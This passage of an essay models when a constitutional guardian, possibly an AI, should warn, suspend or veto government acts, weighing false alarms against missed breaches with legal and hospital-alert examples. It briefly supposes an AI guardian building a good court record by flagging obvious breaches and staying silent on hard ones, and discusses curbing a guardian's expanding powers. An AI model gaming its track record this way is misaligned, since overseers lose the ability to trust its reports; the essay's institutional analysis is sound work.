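Block: *p*(1 − *q*)*H* + (1 − *p*)*qD*

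The block has the smaller loss when

*p*(*q* − *c*)*H* > (1 − *p*)(*q* − *w*)*D*

The left side is the extra harm a block prevents, and the right side is the extra loss from stopping lawful acts.

American judges use a version of this rule when they decide whether to grant a temporary order that lasts until trial. Judge Richard Posner stated it as a formula in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited* (1986). A judge should grant the order if the claimant's chance of winning, multiplied by the harm of refusing the order, exceeds the defendant's chance of winning, multiplied by the harm of granting it. This is the condition above with *c* and *w* at zero and *q* at one, because a refused order protects nobody and the court expects obedience. Posner offered the formula as an aid to analysis and warned that judges usually can't put numbers on its parts.

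### A thousand acts

Suppose a government performs 1,000 acts, of which 10 are unconstitutional. The guardian flags 90% of the unconstitutional acts and wrongly flags 5% of the lawful ones. It therefore produces 9 correct flags and 49.5 false alarms, so *p*, the share of flags that are correct, is about 15%. Suppose also that the government obeys every block and never drops a lawful act because of a warning.

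If warnings stop 80% of the breaches they identify, 1.8 of the 9 go ahead. A block would stop those 1.8 but would also stop 49.5 lawful acts, so *H* must be more than 27.5 times *D* to justify it. If warnings work only 10% of the time, a block stops 8.1 more breaches, and *H* needs to be only about 6 times *D*. Changing one assumption at a time gives these thresholds:

| Assumption | Correct findings | False alarms | *H* / *D* needed if warnings work 80% of the time | *H* / *D* needed if they work 10% of the time |
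|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 9 | 49.5 | 27.5 | 6.1 |
| Guardian catches every breach | 10 | 49.5 | 24.8 | 5.5 |
| Guardian wrongly flags 1% of lawful acts | 9 | 9.9 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| Government commits 100 breaches, not 10 | 90 | 45 | 2.5 | 0.6 |

Catching the breaches a guardian still misses barely changes the case for a veto, while cutting false alarms to 1% cuts the ratio of *H* to *D* needed to justify one to a fifth. An advisory guardian should instead prioritize catching breaches if nobody drops a lawful act because of its warnings, since its false alarms then do little harm. In the citation test described earlier, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught more errors than Claude Opus 4.6 but also objected wrongly more often. With one breach in every 100 acts and warnings that work 80% of the time, *H* would have to be about 50 times *D* to justify a veto at Claude's error rates and 71 times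 at Gemini's. Gemini would therefore be the better choice for an advisory role, and Claude for a veto.

If the guardian raised no false alarms, the condition would favour a block whenever the government obeyed blocks more often than warnings. But the model leaves out Bickel's objection, which applies even to correct rulings. Suppose each block does democratic damage *B* because unelected judges or machines overrule elected officials. With no false alarms and warnings that work 80% of the time, a block is better only if *H* is more than five times *B*.

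### What people would have to believe

No measurement can settle how bad a breach is compared with wrongly stopping a lawful act. A supporter of Germany's climate fund would see blocking it as a serious harm, while an opponent might see it as a benefit. The thresholds can still show what people disagree about. Under the original numbers, someone who thinks that *H* is 10 times *D* should prefer a block if warnings work less than 45% of the time. Two people who agree on that ratio but choose differently must therefore disagree about how governments respond to warnings, which researchers can study.

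Richard Fallon, an American constitutional scholar, argues in *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review* (2008) that *H* is normally larger than *D* where fundamental rights are at stake. Replying to Waldron, he accepts for the sake of argument that courts are no better than legislatures at deciding what rights people have. He compares judicial review to a criminal jury. A federal jury must convict unanimously, which gives each juror a veto and probably increases the total number of wrong verdicts. People accept this because they think convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. Similarly, a country could let either the legislature or the courts stop a law that might violate rights.

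The argument depends on how much worse one error is than the other. Fallon suggests that most people would let three, five or perhaps nine guilty people go free to avoid convicting one innocent person, but not thousands. If constitutional breaches deserved the same weight, a veto would pass the model's test when warnings work 10% of the time and fail it when they work 80% of the time.

Fallon calls his premises contestable, including the assumption that a legislature is more likely to violate fundamental rights by acting than by failing to act. The US Supreme Court's ruling in *Dred Scott* that Congress could not forbid slavery in the federal territories is a counterexample. The law protected people's freedom, so wrongly blocking it did at least as much harm as allowing a law that violates rights.

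### When obedience and compliance vary

A veto has no benefit over a warning if the government obeys it no more often, because *q* then equals *c* and the left side of the condition is zero. If a government follows half of all correct warnings, ignores all mistaken ones and obeys half of all blocks, replacing warnings with blocks prevents no extra breaches and stops about 25 lawful acts. Poland's government came close to treating a veto like a warning in 2016, when it refused to publish the Tribunal's judgments.

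Governments may also obey blocks selectively. Suppose a hostile government follows 10% of correct warnings and 30% of correct blocks, but obeys every mistaken block because it cares little about those acts. A veto then stops 1.8 more breaches than a warning would, instead of 8.1, so the threshold rises from 6.1 back to 27.5. Hostility makes warnings fail, which favours a veto, but it also makes defiance more likely. A veto adds most under a government that ignores advice but still obeys courts, as the German government did over its climate fund.

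A high average rate of compliance can hide the cases in which a veto would help. In this example, all losses are in units of *D*. Eight of the 9 correct findings concern minor breaches with a harm of 2 each, and warnings stop 90% of these. The ninth concerns a cancelled election with a harm of 100, which a warning stops 5% of the time. Warnings then stop about 81% of the breaches. The average harm is about 13, well below the threshold of about 28 for that success rate, so a warning looks better on average. But warnings leave 1.6 units of expected harm from the minor breaches and 95 from the election, a total of 96.6, while blocking every flagged act leads to a loss of 49.5. The averages give the wrong answer because warnings are least likely to stop the most harmful breach.

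A veto can also make breaches harder to find. Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist who studied inspections of coal mines and nursing homes, noticed that staff tipped off friendly inspectors, while those who arrived as tough enforcers learned little. Ministries might similarly show drafts to an adviser but hide them from a guardian that can block them. If this cut the guardian's detection rate from 90% to 60%, a veto that was always obeyed would stop 6 breaches. An advisory guardian that still detected 90%, and whose warnings worked 80% of the time, would stop 7.2, so no value of *H* would justify the veto.

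### Powers by type of act

The simplest response is to give the guardian different powers over different acts. In the example with the cancelled election, suppose the guardian could block only acts that postpone or cancel elections, and that 5 of its 49.5 false alarms concerned such acts. The expected loss would be 6.6 (1.6 from minor breaches and 5 from wrongly blocked acts), compared with 96.6 for warnings alone and 49.5 for blocking everything. This assumes that wrongly blocking a postponement does no more harm than any other mistake, but in an epidemic it could do far more.

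Irreversible harm is a strong reason to let a guardian block an act. In the stapler dispute that Posner decided, the harm to the distributor was irreparable mainly because the supplier was insolvent and might never pay damages. *H* should likewise count only the harm that a later ruling could not repair. If a benefit cut does 10 units of harm to a family and back payments later repair 8, *H* is 2. If a deportation does 10 units of harm that no remedy can repair, *H* is 10. Wrongly blocking a lawful act, such as an evacuation, can also cause irreversible harm.

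Fallon would exempt some laws from review, or allow only very narrow review of them. These include laws that protect one group's rights without threatening another's, and laws that involve a trade-off between fundamental rights. When there is such a trade-off, wrongly blocking a law does the same sort of harm as wrongly allowing it, so the jury comparison no longer supports a veto.

Somebody must decide which group an act belongs to. In Chile the Comptroller General decides, and can remove the president's power to insist by calling an objection constitutional. A legislature could avoid that problem by listing the acts in advance, using tests that need little judgement, such as whether an act changes an election date. But a government could then try to get the same result through an unlisted act, such as cutting the election commission's budget.

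### Delay until a court decides

A guardian could also suspend an act until human judges rule on it. Hospital software has a similar mechanism. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* distinguishes a soft stop, which a doctor can get past by acknowledging the warning, from a hard stop, which may require her to do something more, such as consult a pharmacist, before she can continue.

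Hard stops can be very effective. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* describes a hard stop that required doctors to telephone the laboratory to repeat any of more than 1,200 tests. They did so for only 3% of the alerts. Doctors dismiss ordinary drug warnings much more often, but the comparison is loose because a repeated test is rarely urgent. The reported saving of about $184,000 over two years also left out the doctors' time.

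A block can also cause harm when speed matters. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies, almost all of which found that alerts improved prescribing. But one alert, close to a hard stop, was meant to keep doctors from prescribing a blood thinner with a particular antibiotic, and it delayed urgently needed treatment for four patients.

To compare delay with the other powers, suppose the court rules correctly 90% of the time and that delaying a lawful act costs a tenth of *D*. The 1,000 acts then produce these results:

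| Power | Flagged breaches that go ahead | Cost from lawful acts |
|---|---|---|
| Warning that works 80% of the time | 1.8 | 0 |
| Warning that works 10% of the time | 8.1 | 0 |
| Delay until a court rules | 0.9 | 9.9 *D* |
| Block | 0 | 49.5 *D* |

Half of the 9.9 comes from delaying lawful acts and half from the court's own mistakes. Delay is better than the more effective warning if *H* is more than 11 times *D*, and better than the less effective one if *H* is more than about 1.4 times *D*. An outright block is better than delay only if *H* is more than 44 times *D*. Delay is therefore the best of these powers over a wide range of ratios of *H* to *D*, as long as the judges reach their own view. If they consult a model that makes the same mistakes as the guardian, many of the guardian's false alarms will become final rulings.

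The court must also have enough time. At the original error rates, 10,000 government acts a year would produce 585 urgent cases, about 11 a week. If suspensions lasted until the court reached each case, a backlog would in effect let the guardian veto acts by delaying them. A fixed time limit on suspensions prevents this, but an act then goes ahead if the court hasn't ruled in time. The guardian would probably have to reserve this power for its most serious findings.

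### Power that grows with a track record

A legislature could start a guardian as an adviser and give it stronger powers if courts usually agreed with its findings. But serious findings are rare. Even if courts upheld all of the first 60, the true error rate could still be as high as about 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At five serious findings a year, reaching 60 would take 12 years, and the operator of an AI guardian would probably have replaced the model several times by then. Testing each new version on old cases is faster, but the model may have learned their outcomes from its training text.

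Courts also rule only on findings that someone takes to court, so a guardian could build a good record by flagging obvious breaches and staying silent about difficult ones. Judges would also have to review a random sample of the acts it cleared.

### Escalating responses

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed in 1992 that regulators should respond to offenders in steps, which they drew as a pyramid. A regulator begins with persuasion. If a company does not comply, the regulator sends a warning letter, then imposes fines, then prosecutes, and finally suspends or revokes the company's licence. When the company starts to comply, the regulator returns to persuasion. Ayres and Braithwaite argued that most cases would end at the bottom of the pyramid because companies would know that tougher steps were available.

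They also argued that a regulator with only one drastic sanction is weak because it would rarely dare to use that sanction. Hungary's second fiscal council, for example, never used its veto over the budget. A guardian with several smaller powers might use them more readily.

A constitutional guardian could first publish a finding, then require an answer within two weeks, then sue, and finally suspend the act until a court rules. The law could specify that repeating a breach moves the response up a step. For example, after GAO's findings against the pocket rescission of 2025, a second pocket rescission in 2026 could have triggered an automatic suspension that kept the money available.

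Escalation works badly against someone who needs to succeed only once. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledged that persuasion fails when a purely self-interested offender meets the regulator a single time. A president who cancels an election may never face the next step, so the law would have to respond to such cases with something close to its strongest measure from the start. A cautious government could also commit repeated small breaches, stopping each time before the response became tougher.

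There is limited evidence for having a very tough step at the top of the enforcement pyramid. Braithwaite helped to classify 96 Australian regulators and found a group with enormous powers that hardly ever used them, but he could not tell from the data how well these agencies met their goals. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* argues that violence at the top of the pyramid can be counterproductive, citing research by Erica Chenoweth and colleagues in which nonviolent civilian resistance was twice as likely to succeed as armed struggle. That research is about movements against regimes, not guardians, but it is a reason to be cautious about letting an AI guardian command the police or the army.

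### Powers and acts that expire

A time limit can be useful both for acts the guardian has flagged and for the guardian's own powers. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman designed one for governments that take emergency powers after a terrorist attack. The executive could act alone for one week if the legislature is sitting, or for at most two if it is not. A simple majority could then extend the powers for two or three months. Further extensions of two months each would need majorities of 60%, then 70%, then 80%. After six or seven months, just over a fifth of the legislature could end the emergency by voting against another extension.

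This rule would let the government carry out a flagged act at once, but the act would lapse unless increasingly large majorities supported it. If an unlawful surveillance programme would otherwise cause steady harm for four years, ending it after six months prevents 87.5% of that harm. The rule would not help someone the government deports in the first week.

The rising majority is the important part of the design. *Permanent Emergency* describes an "exit problem", in which constitutions explain how an emergency begins but let it be renewed indefinitely. Ackerman gives the example of Israel, which had been in an official state of emergency since its creation, although a simple majority had to renew each declaration within a year. But even a very large majority can act unfairly. *Judicial Review*, a Cato Institute article, points out that if 80% of a population voted to confiscate the wealth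 of the other 20%, the minority would be more isolated and less able to defend itself than against a narrow majority.

Expiry is harder to apply to the guardian's own powers. If renewing a veto needed 80% of the legislature, any sizeable governing party could end it by voting no. Renewal by a simple majority at the start of each parliament would be easier to achieve, but it would let a newly elected government remove the guardian before doing anything the guardian might block.

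### How a limited power grows

A guardian that starts as an adviser may later gain binding powers. Each scandal in which a government ignores a correct finding gives people a reason to ask for a stronger power, while the harm a veto might do is much harder to see before the veto exists. Ackerman uses the phrase "If you build it, they will come" to describe a similar fear about emergency laws, that once the machinery exists, officials will use it for lesser crises. A power to suspend acts related to elections could spread in the same way to party funding, then broadcasting, then any law that might affect how people vote.

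Fallon considers an objection to his own argument, that if several vetoes are good, a country could keep adding them until every law needed unanimous consent. He answers that a new veto makes most sense when its holder notices things that others miss, and that the harm from wrongly stopping laws eventually outweighs the benefit. In the model, suppose a court already reviews the same 1,000 acts with the original error rates and blocks what it flags, leaving one unconstitutional act and about 940 lawful ones. An AI guardian with a second veto and independent errors would catch 0.9 breaches on average and wrongly stop 47 more lawful acts, so *H* would have to be about 52 times *D* for the second veto to be worthwhile. Real courts review only the cases that people bring, so an AI that read everything could find more breaches than this, but it would also raise false alarms about acts that no court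 would have examined.

Several rules could slow the expansion of the guardian's powers. The law could forbid the guardian to review measures that change its own powers, and require a two-thirds vote of the legislature for each increase. A simple majority could reduce them, but the reduction would take effect only after the next election. This delay would give voters a chance to intervene before a government escaped the guardian, but a guardian that had become oppressive would also keep its veto until the election.
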